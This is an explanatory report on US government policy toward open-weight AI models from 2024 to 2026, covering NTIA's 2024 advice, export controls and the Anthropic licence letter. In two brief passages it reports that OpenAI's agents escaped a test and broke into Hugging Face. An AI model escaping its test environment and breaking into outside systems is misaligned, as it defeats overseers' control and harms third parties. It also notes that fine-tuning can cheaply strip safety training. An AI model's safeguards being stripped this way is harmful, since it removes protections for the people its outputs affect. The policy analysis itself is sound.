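# United States government policy on open-weight frontier AI models since 2024

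## Open weights and the powers the US government has over them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The US government has revisited its policy on these models every year since 2024. In July 2024, the Commerce Department advised President Biden to monitor them but not to restrict them yet. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan promoted American open models as part of a contest with China. In 2026, officials in the Trump administration disagreed over whether Americans should keep using Chinese open models.

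### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Biden signed in October 2023, defines a weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model without further involvement from its developer. One model can have several sets of weights, and a company can publish one set and keep another. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, distinguishes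 in its *Glossary* between the weights after initial training, those saved partway through, and those that result from fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access to the model. CNN's *Open vs. closed* explains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, so customers send requests to a server and get answers but cannot install or inspect the model.

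Open source is a stricter label than open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the developer of an open-source model must release the weights, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and any training data it may legally share. It must describe in detail any data it may not share, such as medical records. Volunteers who tested the definition on existing models passed OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from EleutherAI. They failed Meta's Llama 2 and xAI's Grok, which lacked required components, had unsuitable licences, or both. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that an open-weight release need not include the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute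 the model.

Official usage is looser than this. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) treats openness as a range, with open-weight models at one end and models released with code, training data and weights at the other. NTIA said in its 2024 request for public comment, printed in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that there was no agreement on what "openness" or "wide availability" meant. Whether a developer also releases code and training data matters more to researchers who want to know what went into the model than it does for security policy, since the weights are what let outsiders run and retrain the model.

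### Why publication is final

A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It can delete the original file, but the copies on other people's machines keep working.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with additional safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Once people have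 downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw their copies or make them install a repaired version.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, because their requests never leave their own computers. Closed developers receive every request and can look for signs of fraud or hacking. NTIA warned in its 2024 request for comment that the lack of monitoring for open models could make it easier to create intimate images of real people without their consent, or to spread disinformation on a large scale.

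Open weights also make safeguards harder to maintain. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals. Biden's order named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of open weights, and NTIA adds in its glossary that people can run open models with more permissions than the developer intended, and in other settings. Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 after reports that users could do this, but Anthropic, unlike the developer of an open model, could take the model down and restore it with better safeguards.

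The same permanence is a large part of open models' appeal to users. No developer or government can cut off access, and users can process confidential data without sending it to a third party. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model to diagnose the attack because of closed models' guardrails, CNN reports. The loss of control therefore has benefits as well as drawbacks, and the policy argument is mostly about marginal risk, meaning the danger that publication adds to what closed models, existing open models and other technology already make possible.

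### Distillation

Distillation means training a weaker model on a large number of a stronger model's answers so that it produces similar ones. It is an ordinary technique when the stronger model's owner agrees to it, and companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. US officials and companies allege that several Chinese developers have done it without permission. Distillation requires only the answers, not the weights, so keeping a model closed does not fully protect its capabilities. The developer of a closed model can still notice suspicious traffic and ban the accounts behind it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who run it on their own hardware.

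### American release and American use of Chinese models

US policy has to answer two questions, and public debate often runs them together. May American developers publish their weights? And may Americans use weights that Chinese developers have published? The worry about American release is that criminals or hostile states will pick up a dangerous capability. The worries about American use of Chinese models concern flaws or political slant in the models themselves, dependence on foreign suppliers, and the business that American developers lose. The second set of worries is no longer hypothetical. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that directs requests to many different models. (OpenRouter is one channel among many, so this is not a share of the American market.)

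A government can allow the release of open weights while restricting their use. On October 1, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act. According to the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. If it became law, an American company that sells the government a scheduling tool built on Qwen, the Chinese firm Alibaba's family of open models, would have to rebuild the tool or lose the customer. American companies could still publish their own weights, and would have one fewer competitor for federal business.

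The government also has options between banning open-weight models and freely permitting them. In the summer of 2026, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and technology companies campaigned in defence of open weights generally. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts the companies' case against a ban on foreign or domestic models, but argues that it doesn't follow that open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. That seems logically right. It is less clear that a duty can do much once the weights are out, which suggests that any such duty would have to apply before release.

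### The levers and who holds them

No single federal agency is in charge of open models. The government has several powers it can use, most of which Congress created for other purposes, and not all of them apply to an American firm that wants to publish a model's weights.

| Lever | Who holds it | Could it stop an American firm publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Possibly, if BIS acts before publication |
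| Entity List | BIS | No. It limits what others may supply to listed foreign organisations |
| Sanctions | Treasury Department | Not in their usual form, which bars dealings with named foreign parties |
| Procurement and rules for federal systems | White House budget office, Defense Department, other agencies | No. They govern what agencies and their suppliers use |
| Testing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | No. CAISI can publish findings but has no veto |
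| Funding and computing access | Research agencies, such as the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department | No, though a grant can carry conditions |
| Legislation | Congress | Yes, subject to the courts |
| Public advice | NTIA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | No |

Export controls, the power that deserves the closest attention here, are federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations. According to Lawfare, the letter to Anthropic was the first time the United States had used these controls on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Treating access to a model as an export was equally new. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed"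 letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for one item, instead of writing a general rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* gives the two legal grounds: a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation for cases where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls the application of these powers unsettled.

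It is unclear whether such a letter would work against a company about to publish its weights. In one way, the government's case would be easier than it was with Anthropic, because posting weights on a public site gives the technology itself to any foreigner who wants it, while a hosted model stays on its servers and sends out only answers. But the only general export rule BIS has written for model weights, issued in January 2025, did not cover models whose weights were already "published", as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains. BIS removed the rule's control on weights altogether in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A developer would presumably also claim that publishing weights is protected speech. The June letter tested none of this because it concerned two closed models. The power seems real enough to make a cautious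 company consult its lawyers before publishing, but it would be of very little use once the weights were public.

BIS also cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. The day after the Anthropic letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone may download under a permissive licence. BIS can, however, make it harder for Chinese developers to build models. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies, as Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains. BIS can also put a developer on the Entity List, after which exports of controlled US goods and technology to that developer need a licence. CTB with Zhou Zhou write that as of October 2026 BIS had not listed any Chinese open-model company in response to the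 distillation allegations. Listing is poorly suited to keeping Americans from using Chinese weights, because it restricts what they send to a company, not what they download from it. It could still discourage them from using the weights. The National Law Review warns that a company subject to US export controls could violate them through the way it interacts with a Chinese model.

Treasury sanctions would go further, because they can bar Americans from all dealings with a foreign company. The usual basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Reddie lists among the statutes that may bear on AI. The act gives its powers to the president, who can delegate them to departments other than the Treasury. Biden relied on it in his 2023 order when he told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs. It is less clear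 how sanctions would apply to a free download. CNN reports that the administration could in theory ban Chinese models by executive order, but that officials said in August 2026 they had no plan to do so.

The remaining executive powers mostly work through persuasion or the government's refusal to buy. Procurement decisions can badly hurt an American developer without limiting its right to publish, as Anthropic found when the government designated it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how agencies could use its models. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), CAISI released five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. Its influence depends on whether buyers pay attention to its findings. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, expanded voluntary government review of advanced models but did not require licensing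 or clearance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. Companies may still feel pressure to accept a review, because they know the Commerce Department can also send letters. This did not apply to open models for the time being, because the White House left them out of the review.

Research funding is a less coercive way for the government to influence developers. NTIA recommended in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) that the government support outside research into what these models can do and how to reduce their risks. The terms of federal support matter to a university that trains models on federal computers, but not to a company that pays for its own training.

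Congress could forbid publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, guarantee the right to publish them, or settle how far the export laws reach. In July 2026, after the government's disputes with Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, set out options for them. MeriTalk reports that these included closer oversight, new legislation and waiting for the courts.

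### What Executive Order 14110 asked about open weights

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 led to the federal government's first formal inquiry into open weights. The order also introduced the term "dual-use foundation model", which later documents borrowed. It defined this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

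This definition covers a model that someone could easily modify into a dangerous one, and it applies even if the developer has fitted safeguards against misuse. Both provisions suit open models, which strangers can retrain. But the size requirement excludes small models, however capable they are.

Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a statute for securing supplies needed for national defence, to have Commerce collect reports from companies developing such models. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and how the models had performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. The duty did not forbid anyone to publish weights. Trump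 rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In another order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's.

On open weights, the order contained only a request for advice. Section 4.6 acknowledged "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" when weights are widely available. It directed Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the State Department, to ask companies, academics and the public about the risks of people fine-tuning open models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory or international arrangements that might manage those risks and benefits. Commerce then had to send the president a report with policy recommendations within 270 days of the order, by late July 2024.

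## February to July 2024, the advice to monitor and not restrict

On February 26, 2024, NTIA opened the inquiry that Biden's order required with a request for comment in the Federal Register. The public had thirty days to answer nine groups of questions. NTIA asked whether weights are "widely available" once 10,000 organisations hold them, once a million do, or only when anyone can download them. It also asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail a safety standard.

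NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events. On July 30 it published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being, but to watch for particular risks and build the capacity to respond to them.

### What the commenters wanted

The commenters mostly agreed on method. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, all asked NTIA to look at marginal risk. They disagreed about what that assessment showed. Databricks, a data and AI company, wrote that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed their marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish weights even at the frontier. GitHub thought the available evidence did not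 justify restrictions. OpenAI gave an example of a risk from open weights. It had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and it said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public.

Others wanted precautions short of a ban. The risk analyst Anthony Barrett proposed that developers first offer a model through controlled access, and publish its weights only if no substantial harm appeared over a long enough period. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted the government to have export controls ready for open models with dangerous biological abilities, but did not ask for them immediately. The Abundance Institute (2024), a technology policy group, doubted that officials could draw the distinctions such rules need. It expected dozens or even hundreds of variations in openness, and called the split between open and closed a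 "false binary".

### Marginal risk and its baselines

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it passes three comparisons:

- Open weights must make the risk greater than it is with closed models of the same kind.
- Large general models must pose more of the risk than non-AI technology such as search engines, and more than AI models outside the executive order's definition, including those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
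- Future open models must add to the risk from the ones people can already download.

NTIA applied the same test to benefits. It considered the comparison with existing open models most relevant to policies that would restrict publication, because such restrictions work best before the weights are public.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. For example, a developer might want to publish a new open model that would let an amateur break into a small company's network in 50 hours. The figures in this example are invented because NTIA gives none.

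| What the amateur could use instead | Hours the job would take | Hours the new model saves him |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and free hacking tools | 100 | 50 |
| A closed model, once he gets around its refusals | 70 | 20 |
| The best open model already published | 60 | 10 |

NTIA's test requires a risk to exceed every baseline, so the case for stopping this release depends on the 10 hours a supporter would naturally cite, not the 50 hours an opponent would.

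The baselines also depend on who is attacking and what the closed developer does. If the closed developer spots the amateur and bans him, the attack takes him 100 hours again, and the new open model now saves him 50 hours compared with the closed route. OpenAI in effect argued for this baseline in its comment. A ban doesn't change the comparison with the older open model, because nobody can ban him from using that. An expert who needs only ten hours with her own tools may gain nothing from any of these models. NTIA therefore expected the marginal risk in cybersecurity to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill.

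NTIA used marginal risk because it thought open models should not face stricter rules than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

### The evidence of harm

NTIA found that no model of mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. An endnote mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible exception. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA was more worried about future models, especially those trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, or much better at multi-step reasoning.

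The Johns Hopkins centre was also concerned about biological design tools, which can produce new biological information, whereas chatbots mostly pass on what is already known. It told NTIA about Evo, an open DNA model with 7 billion parameters. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre argued that even if a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model, someone else can add it later through training. It also pointed out that none of the small studies so far had tested models deliberately trained on relevant material such as the virology literature. The finding that models gave no extra help therefore applied to general chatbots, and officials could learn little from it about the specialised tools.

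The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed, and NTIA called the overall effect of open weights uncertain. It thought they might help phishing and similar deceptions most in the near term. The security firm CrowdStrike had found criminals using Llama 2, Meta's open model, to try to obtain employees' login details. Researchers had also removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200, without harming its performance. But attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, a widely used kit for testing break-ins, and might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model.

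The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, distinguished in its response to NTIA between deliberate harms and harms that the organisation running a model does not want, such as a security hole in a power company's software. Developers can reduce the unwanted harms by building in protections, and the agency expected responsibly developed open models to do better here than models the public cannot audit. These protections do much less against someone who wants to cause harm and can remove them.

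The clearest evidence of harm concerned sexual images. People were already using open models to make child sexual abuse material and fake intimate pictures of real people. NTIA judged this an increase in risk over both closed models and older technology, because so many images could be made so quickly, and it warned that platforms and police could not cope with the amount. But its main example, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters, and NTIA knew of no open text-to-image model with more than 10 billion. These models fell outside the executive order's definition, so any rule using the order's size threshold would have missed the best-documented harm. On a strict reading of NTIA's own comparison with small models, this harm would not count as a marginal risk of large ones at all, and NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating.

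The evidence on political fakes was weaker. The fake recording of Biden that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's January 2024 primary was made with a closed voice-cloning model. Campaigners in India used open models to make videos that addressed voters by name, though some accounts after the election suggested AI had mainly helped politicians speak to people in more languages. NTIA concluded that the open models of the time might not make the problem substantially worse. It also reported that researchers disagreed about disinformation, some of whom think that distribution is the hard part and that cheaper production changes little.

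NTIA put off the question of AI systems escaping human control, saying that AI agents were too undeveloped in 2024 for an in-depth discussion of the risk. That judgement looks poor in hindsight, because only two years later OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

### Benefits for research and competition

Outside researchers need model weights for many kinds of safety research. Llama 2, for example, had enabled research on training models from human feedback, a method that NTIA credits to OpenAI, a closed developer. EleutherAI, the non-profit that developed Pythia, told NTIA that even researchers at Google had relied on its public models and training data to study how language models memorise text. Auditors need weights for most useful tests, although a thorough audit also requires data and code. Cybersecurity defenders can fine-tune an open model to detect threats without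 sending sensitive records to another company.

NTIA was cautious about how much open weights would increase competition. It expected them to help companies that build products on top of models, because these companies avoid the cost of training one. It expected little change among the few firms at the frontier, where computing power was the constraint. Meta alone planned to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal programme to give researchers access to computing, had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years. NTIA thought open weights might make the market look more competitive than it was, if many firms entered while a few still controlled the computers and the talent.

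The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was more enthusiastic about open weights. Five days before NTIA published, FTC chair Lina Khan told start-up founders that open weights could free them from the "arbitrary whims of closed developers", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Khan Backs Open AI Models in Bid to Avoid Monopolies* (2024). But she also said, in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan at Y Combinator*, that the cost of engineers, computers and data had given the biggest companies an advantage. In a July 10 post on open weights, FTC staff credited open models with more innovation and consumer choice, and with better privacy when a model runs on the user's own device, according to Jung's *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*. The FTC's statements were mostly about who can enter the market, whereas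 NTIA had to weigh market entry against misuse.

### China and American leadership

In its discussion of foreign policy, NTIA referred to "countries of concern" and named China only in the endnotes. It worried mainly that open models could weaken export controls on chips, which are meant to slow a rival's AI development by limiting its computing power. Training uses most of the computing power needed to build a new model, and a rival that downloads a finished American model can skip that step. It can spend the money it saves on products or staff, and it can learn from the model's design. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese labs had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed similarly.

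Another worry was that foreign armed forces could adapt open models for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms, and American developers would have no way of knowing. NTIA could not say how much open models added to what those countries could achieve with their own research. It also took OpenAI's account of state-backed hackers as a sign that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available, since the hackers had used closed models.

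NTIA weighed these risks against the advantages of having other countries build on American models. Governments and companies that can use a good American model for free have less reason to develop their own, and if they adopted it, that would help the United States set international norms. Developing countries might also use fewer open models from countries of concern. South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland actively supported open models, so openness could strengthen American relations with them. NTIA hoped that the resulting technology would uphold democratic values, but noted that this was "not a given", since people can build whatever they like on open weights.

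This advice assumed that the United States was ahead. NTIA observed that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. On that assumption, there was little need to ask whether Americans should use Chinese models, and the report is almost entirely about the release of American ones. It discusses foreign open models mainly as an option for developing countries and as a reason American restrictions might fail. NTIA noted that publishing models both helps rivals catch up and wins users for American technology, but it did not say which effect was larger.

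### Restrict, monitor or promote

NTIA compared three policies, one of which was to restrict open weights. Restriction could mean a ban on publishing some weights, export controls, licences, or compulsory staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually while checking for harm. These measures might keep dangerous biological models from amateurs and deny rivals a starting point for their own models. But they would slow safety research and could drive investment and talent abroad. The danger would also remain if other countries kept publishing weights, and a rule based on model size would not cover small image models.

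Restricting the release of model weights might also be unconstitutional. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Abundance Institute cited the First Amendment, which some courts have applied to the publication of computer code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. NTIA did not take a side, but thought that a restriction based on something other than expression, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges.

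Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and let it target specific risks instead of openness in general. It would also cost a lot of public money, burden small companies, and perhaps expose trade secrets. NTIA warned that if the government did it badly, it could spend the money without reducing the risks much.

Promotion could mean leaving developers alone, or supporting open models through subsidies and government purchases. This policy would impose the least regulatory burden. But NTIA thought that it would make it harder for the government to understand risks as they developed, and that a model capable of creating new biological or cyber threats could end up with anyone from foreign states to "amateur technologists".

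NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It added that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question. Monitoring let the government impose restrictions later, but only on models that developers had not yet published, so waiting carried a risk. The choice was reasonable if the models of the next year or two were unlikely to be very dangerous, as NTIA's evidence on weapons suggested, at least for general chatbots.

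NTIA also proposed some support for open models, suggesting subsidies and a diplomatic effort on their behalf. NTIA (2024) led with this support in its press release, which had a headline about supporting open models and described the recommendations as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring of risks. The Open Technology Institute, a policy programme that had submitted a comment, welcomed the report's broad approach the same day in a statement titled *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

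### How the monitoring would work

Under NTIA's scheme, the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the results justified it. Much of the evidence would come from closed models. NTIA reasoned that open models would probably gain the abilities of the best closed ones within months or years, so testing closed models could give early warning. It wanted independent or government audits of the leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. It also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo tests before their developers published the weights. The AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, already planned to test leading models. The reporting duty in Biden's order was a second source of test results while it lasted.

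NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the delay between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Commenters disagreed about its length. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, while Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, argued that the delay was shrinking, since open models had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta and EleutherAI thought no reliable general estimate was possible.

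For each risk, including unlikely ones, the government would keep a file with one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to act on the outside world, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easily they can buy a dangerous ingredient. NTIA advised against relying on a model's size. Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including training data, computing power, number of users and measured performance.

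An appendix shows how this might work for the risk that AI helps someone inside the country make a weapon. The two indicators are how much education a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help and how hard the materials are to get. The responses, with their labels in the table below, are to restrict open weights and access to closed models of a certain class ("weights"), restrict the materials ("materials"), or control how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive biological or chemical data ("fine-tuning").

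| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
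| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

If tests show that someone with a relevant master's degree could make the weapon using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If only people with doctorates could make it, the table does not list restricting weights for any type of material. If an average adult could make it but only with heavily regulated materials, restricting weights is the only response listed, presumably because the materials are already controlled.

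NTIA wanted the government to intervene when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. The strictest option would forbid any public access to a model, even through its developer's website. A milder one would allow access through a hosted service but ban publishing the weights. The government could also require hosting sites to keep the weights off their platforms. NTIA thought any such restriction should require significant evidence and would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar rules.

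In many cases NTIA expected downstream measures to work better, such as stronger filters for phishing emails or controls on dangerous materials. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank opposed to new licensing schemes, made a related argument to the FTC in August. It favored using the commission's existing powers against unfair and deceptive practices over California's proposed SB 1047, which it said would require licenses for open-weight models and severely punish developers when others misused them. The FTC could use those powers against a company that harms consumers with an open model, but they are of little use against an anonymous criminal or a foreign army.

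NTIA left most of the decisions in this scheme to others. It offered the table as an illustration and cautioned in the appendix that the thresholds were not proposals. It did not name an agency to run the whole effort, set a date for the first assessment, or estimate the cost. Nor did it explain how to determine when risks "substantially outweigh" benefits, or how to weigh, for example, better safety research against more abusive images. It mentioned export control law as a possible basis for restrictions but did not examine the government's legal authority in detail. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

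### Objections and replies

NTIA conceded that proof of a risk serious enough to justify restrictions might arise only after developers had released the models in question. It proposed testing closed models first, to give warning before open models gained the same abilities. That works only if closed models are far enough ahead, their developers let the government test them, and open models gain dangerous abilities in the same order as closed ones. The last condition looks doubtful in biology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told NTIA that academic labs had built most biological design tools and had released them openly. These tools often have no closed predecessor that could be tested first. Testing before publication would help more, and NTIA recommended it for some models but did not say which.

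Marginal risk can also hide the total of many small steps. In the example of the amateur hacker, the new open model cut the job from 60 hours to 50. Once it is public, 50 hours becomes the baseline. If three more models each save another ten hours, the job takes 20, yet no single release saved more than ten. (Developers can use the same reasoning to defend a release, since each one lowers the marginal risk of the next.)

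One reply to this is that a government can only affect future releases, so it should judge them by what they add. The other comes from NTIA's own appendix, where the indicators measure the total effect, such as who can now make a weapon, regardless of how many models contributed. This seems the better design, but it fits awkwardly with NTIA's rule that the government should act when *marginal* risks outweigh marginal benefits. A threshold on the total also has to be set early, because officials who step in only when the job is down to 20 hours can protect at most those 20 hours.

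Without fixed thresholds, monitoring also binds nobody. A developer could not tell from the report which results would lead to restrictions, and officials could see alarming results and keep watching. NTIA's task, though, was to advise the president, and it had no power to bind anyone. It also had good reason to distrust fixed numbers, given how quickly Llama 3 8B had made the order's size threshold look out of date. That is a reason to avoid thresholds based on size, but a threshold based on what a person can do with a model's help, like the ones in the appendix, would not go out of date in the same way. NTIA could have proposed a few of these as a starting point, or recommended a deadline for other agencies to set them. It did neither, so when CAISI later published test results for Chinese open models, NTIA's scheme included no agreed threshold to compare them with.

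## January to June 2025, an export rule that spared published weights, and its repeal

NTIA's advice influenced export policy within six months. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first general export controls on model weights, and it exempted published weights from them. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI diffusion rule, mostly concerns where American companies may send advanced chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled technology. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days earlier.

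### Which weights needed a licence

Under the rule, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold for requiring developers to report to the government.

BIS would normally approve licence applications for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for anywhere else. But companies with headquarters in the United States or one of these allies could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if they followed set security rules. This exception excluded China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applied to closed models that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips subject to US controls. BIS believed that nobody could train a model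 of this size without such chips.

The rule did not affect people who used a model through a website or programming interface, and American companies did not need a licence to let foreign employees work with the weights. The Commerce Department was stricter in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

BIS mainly wanted to keep weights from hostile governments and terrorists, since stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones. It measured models by training compute because, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute generally perform better. Developers also set a compute budget before training starts, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. BIS did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had similar ones. The compute test was cruder than what NTIA had recommended, and BIS said it would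 consider better measures as they appeared.

### Why BIS exempted published weights

A note to the new control excluded any model whose weights had been "published". In export law, that means anyone can get the weights and pass them on without restriction, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Users could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control.

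The note covers weights that are already public, and other documents suggest that developers did not need a licence to publish new ones. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule "does not in any way inhibit" the publication of open models' weights. The rule's security guidelines for data centres, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, end with an "exemption for intentional publication" of weights, data or code.

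The exemption for published weights let an American developer post a model trained on 10<sup>27</sup> operations on a public site, where anyone in Beijing could download it. But the developer would have needed a licence, and probably wouldn't have got one, to send the same weights to one Brazilian company while keeping the model closed. *The Open Weight Paradox* concludes that the exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". That seems too strong, because a developer that didn't intend to publish its best model would still have had to protect any copies it kept abroad. However, the rule couldn't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model.

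BIS gave several reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open model trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It also judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less compute and partly because closed developers had better algorithms that they kept secret. And it thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It listed benefits similar to NTIA's and added that small companies had built many of the leading translation tools on open models.

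The first reason means that the exemption made no difference to the open models of January 2025, since they were all below the threshold. It would matter only when someone published a model above the threshold, and by then BIS's evidence about weaker models might be out of date. BIS seems to have recognised this. Citing NTIA's report, it wrote that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what action to take if the risks grew.

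### How an open release could free closed models

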